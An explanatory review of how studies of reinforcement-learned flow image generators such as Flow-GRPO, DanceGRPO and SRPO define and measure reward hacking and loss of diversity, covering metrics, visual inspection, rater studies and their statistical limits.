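# How studies of reinforcement-learned flow image generators measure diversity and reward hacking

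## Training flow image generators by reinforcement learning

A flow image generator is a text-to-image model that turns random noise into a picture by following a learned velocity field. Since 2025, many researchers have fine-tuned such models by reinforcement learning. The generator makes images, an automatic scorer rates them, and the network is updated to make images like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or training reward, only approximates what people want from a picture, so it can rise while the pictures get worse or more alike, which researchers call reward hacking.

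Two papers from May 2025 started this work. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) and reported very little reward hacking. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu et al., 2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a larger generator from Black Forest Labs, along with the older diffusion model Stable Diffusion and two video generators, HunyuanVideo and SkyReels-I2V. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counted more than 200 follow-up papers. SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev remain the usual base models, the generators before reinforcement learning against which papers measure any change. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) uses both, along with the newer FLUX.2-Klein.

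### From noise to image

Flow matching trains a network on blends of pictures and noise. Take a real image $x_0$ and a sample of Gaussian noise $x_1$ of the same size, pick a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mix them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The blend $x_t$ is the clean image $x_0$ at $t=0$ and pure noise $x_1$ at $t=1$. Along the straight line between them, it changes at the constant rate $x_1 - x_0$, called the velocity. The network $v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ learns to predict this velocity from the blend, the time $t$ and the prompt $c$. Many pairs of image and noise pass through nearly the same blend, so the best prediction is the average of their velocities, and these averages make up the velocity field.

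To generate a picture, a sampler draws noise, then repeatedly uses the network to predict the velocity and takes a small step towards $t=0$. SD3.5-M takes 40 steps by default. (Some texts, such as *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* by Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), reverse this convention and put noise at $t=0$.) A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, and the ordinary sampler adds no randomness after that, so the image is a deterministic function of seed and prompt, as Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* Per-prompt variety, which is how much the images differ when one prompt runs with different seeds, therefore depends on the learned map from noise to image, and reinforcement learning changes that map.

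Samplers usually add classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference. This strengthens adherence to the prompt and usually reduces variety, so the guidance strength matters when comparing a generator before and after training. Zhang and Liu sampled SD3.5-M and its trained version at the same strength, 4.5. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) also samples the base model at 4.5, but one of its trained models needs no guidance and so takes half as much computation per image. Comparing those two would mix the effect of training with the effect of switching guidance off, so the paper adds a second comparison with the base model at strength 1, where guidance has no effect.

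### Why training needs a random sampler

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO are policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that led to a high reward. Each sampling step counts as one action. The deterministic sampler suits these methods poorly because it can move from any given blend to only one next blend. The seed is then the only source of variation, and the probabilities needed for the update take a lot of computation.

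Both papers solve this by adding fresh noise at every step and adjusting the step's direction to compensate, so that in theory the distribution of blends at each time stays the same. Each step is then a draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The network sets its centre, and a fixed schedule sets its spread $\sigma_t$. Liu and colleagues used $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with $a = 0.7$. At $a = 0.1$ the reward rose slowly, and with too much noise the images degraded badly and training failed.

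They also cut the number of sampling steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times faster. The ten-step images show colour drift and blurred detail, but this does little harm because the method uses only the ranking of images made under the same conditions. They return to 40 steps at test time, and Xue and colleagues likewise return to the deterministic sampler for evaluation. The images rewarded in training therefore differ somewhat from the images evaluated later.

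### Groups and advantages

GRPO, the second half of both names, stands for group relative policy optimization, a method that first served to train language models. For each prompt the generator makes a group of $G$ images. A reward function $R$ scores each finished image $x^i$, and each score becomes an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R(x^i, c) - \text{mean}\big(R(x^1,c), \dots, R(x^G,c)\big)}{\text{std}\big(R(x^1,c), \dots, R(x^G,c)\big)}$$

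Liu and colleagues used groups of 24, and Xue and colleagues groups of 12.

Suppose the prompt asks for four dogs, and the reward is the one Flow-GRPO uses for counting, one minus the relative error in the count. A group of four images shows 4, 3, 3 and 2 dogs. The scores are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the steps that produced the first image more probable and those that produced the last one less probable. The two images with three dogs have no effect. The reward is computed only when the image is complete, so every step of an image receives the same advantage. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities.

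Under the formula as written, four images that score 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.96 get exactly the same advantages as the four above, although their scores hardly differ from one another. A difference that may be only error in the reward model would then affect training as much as a missing dog. According to *CANDOR* (2026), Flow-GRPO's code subtracts the group mean, as the formula does, but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, across prompts. If that standard deviation were 0.25, the earlier group would get advantages of +1, 0, 0 and −1, and this one +0.04, 0, 0 and −0.04. Papers that quote the formula but run the code may therefore describe slightly different training from what they ran.

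The model can learn from a group of images only through the differences among them. Zhang and Liu analyze this for criteria that an image either meets or fails. If the base model succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ images contains no success with probability $(1-p)^G$. For a prompt that the model gets right one time in twenty, about 29% of groups of 24 contain no correct image, and those groups carry no information about the criterion.

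Xue and colleagues start all 12 images in a group from the same noise, so the images differ only because of the noise added during generation. They report that using separate starting noise led to reward hacking and unstable training in video generation.

### The KL penalty

Nothing in the advantage holds the generator near its starting point. Flow-GRPO therefore subtracts a penalty from the objective, a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current generator and the base model. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here both distributions are Gaussians with the same spread, so for a step of length $\Delta t$ it reduces to a squared distance between two velocities:

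$$D_{\text{KL}} = w_t\,\big\| v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}} \big\|^2, \qquad w_t = \frac{\Delta t\,\big(2t + (1-t)\,\sigma_t^2\big)^2}{8\,t^2\,\sigma_t^2}$$

The subscript "ref" marks the base model, and both networks receive the same blend, time and prompt. The factor $w_t$ depends only on the time, the step length and the noise schedule. The penalty is zero when the two networks predict the same velocity and grows with the square of the gap, regardless of the gap's direction. A shift that repairs a malformed hand therefore receives the same penalty as one that gives every portrait the same face, if both move the velocity equally far.

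Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 for their object and text tasks and 0.01 for their preference task. Xue and colleagues saw minimal difference in performance without the penalty and leave it out by default. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) compares its own method with a Flow-GRPO baseline that also lacks the penalty, arguing that the penalty slows quality gains too much. Results labeled "Flow-GRPO" can therefore come from a generator trained with or without the penalty, and a finding about diversity in one may not hold for the other.

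### Training rewards and quality scores

Some training rewards apply fixed rules. GenEval is a benchmark of short prompts about objects, such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear". An object detector finds the objects in the image, and rules compare their types, number, colours and positions with the prompt. Flow-GRPO gives partial credit for correct counts and the remainder for the correct colour or position. According to Zhang and Liu, the credit for position in the released code is all or nothing.

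Text-rendering prompts have the form *A sign that says "..."*, and optical character recognition (OCR) software reads the sign in the generated image. The reward is $\max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\, 0)$, where $N_e$ is the smallest number of single-character edits needed to turn the rendered text into the requested text and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text. A sign that should read OPEN but reads OPFN gets a reward of 0.75.

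These rules are easy to verify, but errors by the detector or the reader can make their results wrong. In a GenEval example from Zhang and Liu, SD3.5-M draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy, and the detector labels it a teddy bear, so the image fails.

Other rewards come from models of human preference. People see two images for the same prompt and choose the better one, and a model learns to predict their choice. It gives the images scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the usual formula for the probability that people prefer the first is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Once trained, the model can score a single image for a prompt, and that score serves as the reward. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, measured how often such models pick the same image as people, which guessing would do 50% of the time. PickScore did so for 70.5% of pairs in its own test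 set and 65.6% in the HPSv3 test set, where the HPSv3 model reached 76.9%.

Ma and colleagues also list the human choices behind the main preference models. Liu and colleagues describe the two general quality scores, Aesthetic and DeQA, which do not use the prompt. Both accounts mention CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

| Score | Input | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | image, requested objects | object detector plus fixed rules |
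| OCR accuracy | image, requested text | text reader plus edit distance |
| CLIP score | image, prompt | match between picture and text according to CLIP |
| PickScore | image, prompt | CLIP after fine-tuning on about 584,000 choices by users |
| HPSv2 | image, prompt | CLIP after fine-tuning on about 798,000 choices by annotators |
| HPSv3 | image, prompt | vision-language model after training on more than a million choices |
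| ImageReward | image, prompt | an image-and-text encoder (BLIP) after training on about 137,000 choices |
| UnifiedReward | image, prompt | one reward model for both image understanding and image generation |
| Aesthetic | image | linear formula on CLIP features that predicts visual appeal |
| DeQA | image | multimodal language model that rates distortion, damaged texture and similar faults |

A score can be a training reward in one paper and an outside evaluator in another. Flow-GRPO uses PickScore as a training reward, while *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* trains on HPSv2.1, a release of HPSv2, and uses PickScore as an outside evaluator. PickScore, HPSv2 and Aesthetic all build on CLIP.

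Training prompts are a poor choice for measuring image quality when they all ask for a narrow range of objects. Liu and colleagues instead used prompts from DrawBench, a varied set that Chitwan Saharia and colleagues published in 2022 to test text-to-image models in general. On these prompts they computed Aesthetic, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores for generators trained on narrow tasks, such as counting objects or spelling words on signs.

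### One image at a time

Every score in the table is computed from a single image, with or without a prompt. GRPO compares the scores of the images in a group, but not the images themselves. If all four images in the earlier example show four dogs, each scores 1 and every advantage is zero, whether the images differ in breed and landscape or are identical.

Training can also reduce variety when the reward doesn't favor similar images. If three nearly identical images in a group score 0.9 and a fourth, quite different one scores 0.8, the formula gives the three +0.58 each and the fourth −1.73. The update then makes images like the fourth less likely, even though the 0.1 gap in score may reflect a difference in quality too small for any human viewer to notice.

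Zhang and Liu propose that, because the network responds smoothly to changes in the starting noise, an update that makes one successful path more probable also moves neighbouring seeds towards the same picture. In the limit, every seed would end at one of the best images in its group. The noise distribution stays fixed, but training can map many different noise samples to a single image. The KL penalty discourages this change but does not measure it.

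Training rewards usually depend on each image separately, but *DiverseGRPO* adds a term that depends on the distribution of the generated images, so the reward can include variety.

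## What a claim of no reward hacking says

Liu and colleagues write in the Flow-GRPO abstract that "little to no reward hacking occurred". They mean that rewards did not rise "at the cost of image quality or diversity", and they add that both stayed stable in their experiments. In the introduction they write "very little reward hacking", which implies that some occurred.

The explanation covers both quality and diversity, but Liu and colleagues report numbers only for quality. Each of the four scores they computed on DrawBench prompts rates a single image, so none measures how much the images for one prompt differ. Their evidence for diversity is sample pictures. They also set no threshold for "stable", so a reader can't tell how large a loss they would still have called stable.

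The claim applies to generators trained with the KL penalty. When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty, quality scores dropped sharply on the object and text tasks, and variety collapsed on the preference task. They count both results as reward hacking.

### What counts as a loss

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on a training method meant to prevent hacking, give a formal definition, which they credit to Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan. Write $\tilde R$ for the training reward and $R$ for the true reward, meaning what people actually want from a picture. $J(\pi, R)$ is the average of $R$ over the images that a generator $\pi$ makes, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model. The training reward is hackable if

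$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde R)$$

In words, at least one generator that gets the highest possible training reward is worse than the base model by the true reward.

Hackability in this sense is a property of the reward and doesn't depend on any particular training run. For example, the text-rendering reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the sign spells the requested word. One generator could reach it by painting OPEN on a bakery window, and another by putting the same letters on grey static. If people would prefer the base model's pictures, spelling errors included, to the static, then the reward is hackable. Almost any reward that checks one aspect of a picture is hackable. Users want to know whether a given run produced pictures like the static, but the definition can't settle that, because real runs stop short of the maximum.

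He and colleagues compare the trained generator with the base model on scorers not used in training, and count a lower score as hacking. Whether they find hacking therefore depends on which scorer stands in for the true reward. After they trained SD3.5-M on GenEval without a KL penalty, its CLIP score rose slightly, from 28.2 to 28.4, while its HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 to 6.73.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking using human judgement instead of a true reward. Hacking occurs when reward scores increase but people judge the images to be of lower quality or to have undesirable visual patterns. Researchers can apply this definition to images from a real run without specifying a true reward, but it leaves open who judges, what question they answer and how many of the images have to look worse.

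Researchers also disagree about the starting point for the comparison. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes hacking as a stage of training in which the training reward keeps rising while a separate quality score declines. Suppose the reward rises throughout, and the quality score is 10 for the base model, 12 halfway through training and 11 at the end. By this description the generator has entered the hacking stage, because its quality score has fallen since the halfway point, but the comparison in GARDO would show no problem, because the score is still above the base model's.

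In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image generator rather than a flow model, on several different rewards. They concluded that hacking was pervasive. Yet on WISE, a benchmark that scores consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, every trained version beat the untrained model on all three. Training on the preference model HPS, for example, raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452. Their evidence for hacking was falls in other scores during training and visible defects such as duplicated limbs. Adding a reward that penalizes such defects raised realism further, to 0.576, so training on HPS alone fell well short of what training could achieve.

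### Five changes under one name

Researchers use "reward hacking" for at least five changes in a generator, and any one of them can happen without the others.

A generator can exploit a flaw in the scorer by producing images that score well because the scorer misjudges them. Hong and colleagues found images in which a human body merges with a bear's head, and this kind of failure appeared under every reward they tried. An object detector may still find a bear in such an image, which raises the reward.

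Wang, Liang and colleagues use "over-optimization" and "reward hacking" as synonyms. They write that a training reward typically agrees with the true objective only for a short period, after which further training can make the images worse. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training with pairwise comparisons, distinguishes two effects of dividing scores by a very small standard deviation within a group. The generator optimizes too hard for trivial differences in score, and it picks up the scorer's biases because the division enlarges those too. The first effect could do damage even with an unbiased scorer, if its scores were noisy.

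A generator can forget skills even if its scorer makes no errors. If it trains only on signs, it can lose some of its ability to paint landscapes, because a text reader gives no information about them, even if it never misreads a sign. Hong and colleagues saw a related pattern when they trained on an object detector's scores, which rose steadily while human-preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores fell. They call this kind of mismatch "a direct manifestation of reward hacking", although the detector may have been right about every object.

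Style drift is a shift in the look of all the images, which can happen while their content stays correct. Wang, Li and colleagues report that training on UnifiedReward pushed images towards an unnaturally dark style and that training on HPSv2 made them over-saturated.

Finally, the generator can lose variety. Liu and colleagues describe outputs that converge to a single style, with different seeds producing nearly identical pictures. Zhang and Liu's account of neighbouring seeds suggests that this can also happen without a flaw in the scorer.

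The distinction matters for fixing these problems as well as for measuring them. A better object detector would help prevent merged bodies but would not help a generator that can no longer generate landscapes. Adding scorers can also help with one change and not another. Liu and colleagues tried combining the task reward with preference and quality scores, but dropped this because the images became locally blurry and less diverse.

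### Hard cases

The definitions give different verdicts on cases that are likely to come up.

| Case | Liu and colleagues | He and colleagues, formal definition | Ba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A style shift that raters prefer | no hacking, if variety holds | no hacking, if the true reward is rater preference | no hacking |
| Better images with less variety | hacking | no hacking | no hacking, if raters see one image per prompt |
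| A defect on 2% of prompts, gains elsewhere | unclear, as there is no threshold | no hacking, if the average rises | hacking on those prompts |

For the style shift, suppose training makes every picture more saturated and raters prefer the saturated version to the base model's picture 60% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues would probably still be suspicious, since they count drift towards saturation as hacking. But they call the style they observed unnatural, and raters who like it would disagree. The 60% also comes from comparing two pictures at a time, and a person may choose the saturated one every time and still dislike a gallery in which everything is saturated.

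The formal definition doesn't capture a loss of variety when the images improve, because $J$ is an average of values given to each image separately. Suppose the base model makes four pictures for a prompt, with true rewards of 6, 7, 8 and 7, for an average of 7. If the trained model makes the picture worth 8 every time, the average rises to 8, and no $R$ that rates images separately can account for the lost variety. He and colleagues nevertheless describe reduced diversity as a consequence of hacking and report a diversity score in their experiments, although their formula doesn't measure diversity.

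An average score can rise despite a rare defect. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 prompts. An outside score rises by 0.1 on 980 of them and falls by 2 on the other 20, where faces come out melted. The average change is $(98 - 40)/1000$, or +0.058, so the generator looks better overall.

Ba and colleagues make the same point about averages and propose the Joint Collapse Rate, the share of images that do worse than the baseline on every one of several scorers. This rate would include the melted faces if all the scorers scored them below the baseline. But if each of four scores were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, one image in 16 would do worse on all four by chance, and the share would be higher if the scorers tended to agree. Two additional images in a hundred could easily go unnoticed against that background.

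If a defect affects 2% of prompts, a random sample of 100 prompts contains no affected prompt about 13% of the time, and a random sample of 20 contains none about 67% of the time. The few dozen pictures printed in a paper could therefore show no sign of the defect even if they were chosen at random.

### The disagreement over PickScore

Two research groups appear to disagree about the effects of training a generator on PickScore. In the supplement to *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues write that PickScore rewards "exhibit relatively minor reward hacking", which is their stated reason for using a different clipping range on that task. Liu and colleagues report that variety collapses when a generator trains on PickScore without the KL penalty.

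The training setups are similar. Both groups fine-tuned SD3.5-M on the same prompts, and Wang, Liang and colleagues left out the KL penalty in their main experiments. Their runs may differ in length, and their method changes the clipping, so the results could really differ. But the measurements differ more obviously than the training does.

Wang, Liang and colleagues built a "gold score" from HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, and they describe it as based solely on image quality. The score would not penalize a generator for returning the same excellent portrait for every seed. Their human evaluation covers GenEval and text rendering, and the supplement has no comparison of seeds for PickScore.

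Liu and colleagues also saw no fall in their image-quality scores after PickScore training without the penalty. They suspect this is because PickScore overlaps with those scores. They noticed the collapse by looking at pictures from different seeds.

This is more than a difference of definition. In the main paper, Wang, Liang and colleagues list diversity first among the things that severe hacking degrades, so they would probably count a collapse under PickScore as hacking if they saw one. However, their gold score does not measure diversity. Running their PickScore-trained baseline with several seeds per prompt and comparing the pictures would show whether the findings conflict.

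### Whether the measure would have fallen

Most claims of no reward hacking mean only that the measures the researchers ran did not fall. The more likely hacking was to lower those measures, the stronger the evidence that none occurred.

Suppose that, before any evaluation, a run is as likely to be hacked as clean, and that a score drops in one clean run out of ten. If it drops in nine hacked runs out of ten, a steady score lowers the chance of hacking from 50% to 10%. If it drops in only four hacked runs out of ten, the chance is still 40%. If it drops equally often in hacked and clean runs, the chance stays at 50%, however many prompts the researchers used.

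Flow-GRPO includes a partial check of this kind, although Liu and colleagues present it as a test of the KL penalty. When they removed the penalty on the object and text tasks, the quality scores fell. The scores can therefore detect the sort of damage that those rewards cause, and their steadiness with the penalty is evidence that this damage was small. The check fails on the PickScore task, where variety collapsed without the penalty but the quality scores held up. Steady quality scores on that task are therefore no evidence about variety.

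Hong and colleagues tested scorers directly. They assembled 202 pairs of images for the same prompt, with human labels, in which one image had visible artifacts and the other had none. They then counted how often each scorer gave the clean image the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The test included all four of the scores that Liu and colleagues used:

| Score | Accuracy | Ties |
|---|---|---|
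| ImageReward | 68% | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 65% | 92 |
| DeQA | 51% | 0 |
| Aesthetic | 42% | 0 |

The Aesthetic score favoured the flawed image more often than the clean one. The test set is small and mostly covers structural faults such as malformed objects. DeQA targets distortion and damaged texture, so its 51% on this set is consistent with its sharp fall in Flow-GRPO's runs without the penalty. Because of that 51%, though, a steady DeQA score is weak evidence that a model's images have no extra limbs.

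A scorer that often errs on single pairs can still detect a widespread defect, because errors average out. If the gaps between clean and flawed images follow a bell curve, an accuracy of 68% corresponds to an average gap of about 0.47 standard deviations. Over 1,000 prompts, the uncertainty in the average is about 0.03 standard deviations, so a defect in every image would lower the ImageReward average by about 15 times the uncertainty. A defect on 2% of prompts would move the average by only about a third of the uncertainty, too little to distinguish from chance. Under the same assumptions, an Aesthetic score with 42% accuracy would rise as the defect spread.

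## Visual inspection and human raters

Researchers have found several forms of reward hacking by looking at images from trained generators. Which forms they see depends largely on the training reward.

### Visible exploits by training reward

Training on HPSv2.1 tends to make images glossy and harshly lit. Xue and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on it with DanceGRPO and called the results unnatural and "oily". Two other teams used the same method, base model and reward. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, saw excessive gloss and pronounced highlights along edges. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Back to Move Forward*, reported abnormal lighting, exaggerated highlights and too much local contrast. Both teams were comparing DanceGRPO with their own methods, so they had a reason to look for its faults,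 but Xue's team reported the oily look in its own method.

When Wu and colleagues trained with DanceGRPO on PickScore, the images became too dark overall. They were full of fine texture, but the outlines of objects were blurry and their structure was hard to make out. Shen and colleagues say PickScore gives high scores to purple images and to smooth ones, though smoothness is nearly the opposite of dense texture. The two teams used different training methods, so there may be more than one way to reach a high PickScore.

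In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used about 800,000 human comparisons to build a reward model that scores latents, the compressed images that SD3.5-M decodes into pixels only at the end of generation. They then trained SD3.5-M on this reward with Flow-GRPO-Fast, a variant of Flow-GRPO that uses less compute and learns only from the first three sampling steps. By step 780, people appeared in scenes whose prompts did not mention any, and images drifted towards anime or illustration unless the prompt asked for a photograph. The team noticed that the reward model scored images with people in them higher. It also suspects that scoring latents underweights some faults that are visible only in pixels.

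Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, found a drift in the opposite direction. Most of them work at Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where people vote between images from competing models. They trained FLUX.2-dev with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that learns from noised copies of the generated images instead of from the sampling steps. Their reward combined a human-preference model with two checklists, one for content that the prompt requested and one for unwanted additions. In 205 failure cases from their best first-stage model, they repeatedly found that the model added unrequested, garbled text, for example on a napkin, and replaced requested drawing styles with cinematic photorealism. A prompt that named the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow produced something close to a photograph,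 although the base model had kept her style.

Each part of that reward also left its own mark when Ban's team used it without the others:

- With only the preference model, images gained generic decoration and sometimes lacked the requested content.
- With only the checklist for requested content, images lost detail, and some lost the requested style.
- With both of these but no check on additions, the generator inserted extra objects. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the trained model also put a solid wooden horse on the table.
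- With the check on additions applied to every prompt, harmless background detail disappeared too, in one case leaving plain white.

The wooden horse probably came from the checklist, in which another model answers yes-or-no questions about the image. A solid toy makes it easier to answer yes to a question about toys.

Whether an addition is a fault also depends on the prompt. Ban and colleagues point out that a woman or some flowers would be a legitimate choice in an Impressionist picture of a country road. An automatic classifier sorted their roughly 10,000 training prompts by how much freedom they allow, and marked only 3,140 as calling for strict adherence. When two team members sorted 400 evaluation prompts by hand, they agreed with the classifier on 78%. By the same reasoning, some of the unrequested people in the latent-reward images may be acceptable individually, but their repeated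 appearance across unrelated prompts is evidence of a fault.

Other rewards and settings also cause visible flaws. For example, training on text rendering can produce oversized lettering. Flaws can also come from the training procedure rather than the reward. Xue's team found that adding too much noise during sampling sometimes left the trained generator's images noisy.

### How researchers inspect images

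These papers usually present a grid of images as evidence, with one prompt per row and one model per column, often with the base model on the left. Shen's team uses the same seed across a row, so the models start from the same noise and most of the visible difference comes from training. Wu and colleagues also draw red boxes around the faults and enlarge them.

A sequence of snapshots can show where training is heading. Xue and colleagues show images for one prompt, a blue sports car parked on a road, at iterations 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 of training FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1. The tones get brighter and the details richer as training goes on. In the caption, they treat this partly as an improvement, but also say that adding a CLIP reward is crucial. A reader who saw only iteration 60 might reasonably call the change a gain and would not know that it continues.

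A grid can also keep the prompt fixed and vary the seed, the only one of these layouts that shows per-prompt variety. Xue's team did this for a prompt about a boy with yellow hair cycling on a country road, and reported that different seeds tend to give similar images after training. Flow-GRPO similarly reports near-identical pictures without the KL penalty. Xue's team's result rests on one prompt, so it shows that this loss of variety can happen but not how common it is.

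Printed pictures are a small sample and often miss an exploit that affects only 2% of prompts. Twelve randomly chosen prompts show none of it with probability

$$0.98^{12} \approx 0.78$$

If an exploit affects 2% of prompts, a grid of twelve images will usually look clean. A researcher would need 149 random prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once. Twelve clean images rule out, at the 5% level, only exploits that affect more than about 22% of prompts. Any grid will show a change in lighting or colour that touches almost every image, but it will usually miss a change that depends on the subject of the prompt.

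The calculation assumes that every image from an affected prompt shows the fault. If only half of the seeds for an affected prompt produce it, one image from a randomly chosen prompt has a 1% chance of showing it. With one image from each of twelve prompts, there is an 89% chance that none shows it.

It also assumes a random choice, and authors don't usually say how they chose their examples. Selection can hide a common fault. If half the images for a prompt are defective and a researcher makes four and prints the best, the printed image is defective only when all four are, about 6% of the time. Selection can also exaggerate a fault when researchers choose examples from a rival method to show its weaknesses. A printed grid is therefore good evidence that a fault exists, but not of how often it occurs.

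The person inspecting the images usually knows which model made each one. Someone who expects DanceGRPO images to look oily may see oil in an ordinary highlight, but excuse the same highlight in an image from the method they are proposing. Red boxes marking flaws in a figure give readers the same expectation. Hiding the model names and shuffling the order takes little effort, but researchers mostly do so only when they recruit raters.

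Some faults are also hard to see without the base model's picture. Ban and colleagues built automatic detectors for their two findings. The one for garbled text looks at a single image, since malformed letters are wrong in any picture. The one for photographic drift compares the trained model's image with the base model's image for the same prompt, because it is hard to judge from one picture whether a storybook scene is too photographic. They show this detector each pair in both orders, in case position affects its answer. Similarly, people inspecting a grid without the base model's images would see the nonsense on the napkin but could easily miss a gradual change of style.

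Examining failures, as with the 205 cases, makes better use of limited attention. Suppose the trained model does worse than the base model on 200 of 1,000 prompts, and an exploit affects 20 of those 200 and no others. The exploit then affects 10% of the cases examined instead of 2%. A random sample of twelve failures would miss it 28% of the time, and examining all 200 would find all 20 examples. This works only if the method for finding failures counts the exploit as a failure. If the comparison rewards the exploit, the affected cases will be among the wins, which nobody examines.

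### DanceGRPO with and without a CLIP reward

Visual inspection led Xue and colleagues to change their training reward. They compared training on HPSv2.1 alone with training on HPSv2.1 and the CLIP score together. Because the two scores have different scales, they compute an advantage for each score within the group and add the advantages rather than the raw scores. If a glossy image is one standard deviation above its group's average on HPSv2.1 and 0.8 standard deviations below it on CLIP, its combined advantage is only +0.2, so training barely reinforces it.

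On FLUX.1-dev, the averages came out as follows.

| Training reward | HPSv2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

Adding CLIP reduced the gain in HPSv2.1 by a little over two fifths, but Xue's team found that the images looked more natural. They show this for several prompts, including "A photo of cup", where training on HPSv2.1 alone gives an oily look. They report no rater study that compares the two versions.

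The GenEval scores support their judgement that something went wrong with HPSv2.1 alone. GenEval, which neither training run used, fell by about 0.10 with HPSv2.1 alone and rose slightly above the base model with HPSv2.1 and CLIP together. The rise in the CLIP score is weaker evidence because the combined reward included CLIP. None of these metrics measures gloss, and PickScore was highest for the version that looked oily.

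The damage also depended on the base model. When the same team ran the comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older and weaker generator, training on HPSv2.1 alone raised the CLIP score from 0.363 to 0.380 and GenEval from 0.421 to 0.521. A weak generator may have so much room to improve that even a flawed reward helps with nearly everything.

Shen and colleagues doubt that combining rewards removes a bias. They write that CLIP's tendency towards underexposed images offsets HPSv2.1's tendency towards oversaturation, so the mixture is a compromise between two faults. On this view, the cup looks natural because the two errors happen to cancel. Their example is a single prompt about a girl riding a wolf through a forest, and the numbers above aren't enough to tell whether they are right. If they are, the balance would depend on each reward's weight and would need retuning for each new pair.

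### Studies with human raters

Shen's team ran the most detailed human study of these generators. All the methods started from FLUX.1-dev and trained on HPSv2.1. Because the reward model is a neural network, all of them except DanceGRPO can calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score and pass that information back into the generator. Of these methods, the team reimplemented ReFL and DRaFT-LV, which already existed, and developed Direct-Align.

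SRPO extends Direct-Align by scoring each image twice, once with words for a desired quality such as realism added to the prompt and once with words for its opposite. The reward is the difference between the two scores, so gloss that raises both equally does not change it.

Ten annotators and three experts took part. The experts trained the annotators beforehand, and the team had a procedure for resolving disagreements. The study used 500 prompts, the first 125 from each of four categories in the HPSv2 benchmark. Five annotators judged each prompt, grading text alignment, realism and artifacts, detail, and aesthetics as Excellent, Good, Pass or Fail. The table gives the percentage of Excellent grades.

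| Generator | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (base model) | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that methods that directly optimize the reward produce less realistic images than the base model because of reward hacking. This holds for ReFL, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align, but DRaFT-LV was about level with the base model, at 8.3% against 8.2%.

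Given the size of the study, the fall in realism under DanceGRPO is credible but not certain. Each generator received 2,500 ratings, five for each of 500 prompts. If all the ratings were independent, the gap of 2.9 points would be about four times its standard error. But people rating the same picture tend to agree, and if the ratings carried only as much information as 500 independent ones, the gap would be 1.8 times its standard error. DanceGRPO's smaller fall in aesthetics, from 9.8% to 8.5%, could be due to chance even if all the ratings were independent.

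DanceGRPO scored higher than the base model on five automatic metrics (Aesthetic, PickScore, ImageReward, DeQA and HPSv2.1), but in the same comparison raters gave it fewer Excellent grades for realism. SRPO had the same HPSv2.1 score as the base model but received almost five times as many Excellent grades for realism.

The realism results need some care because the grade combines realism with the absence of artifacts, and only one of the four prompt categories consists of photographs. A generator that drifted towards photorealism on paintings and anime, as FLUX.2-dev did in the Arena experiments, might score higher for a change that the user did not want. SRPO also trained directly for realism, which this scale rewards. The percentage of Excellent grades would not change if images shifted from Good to Fail.

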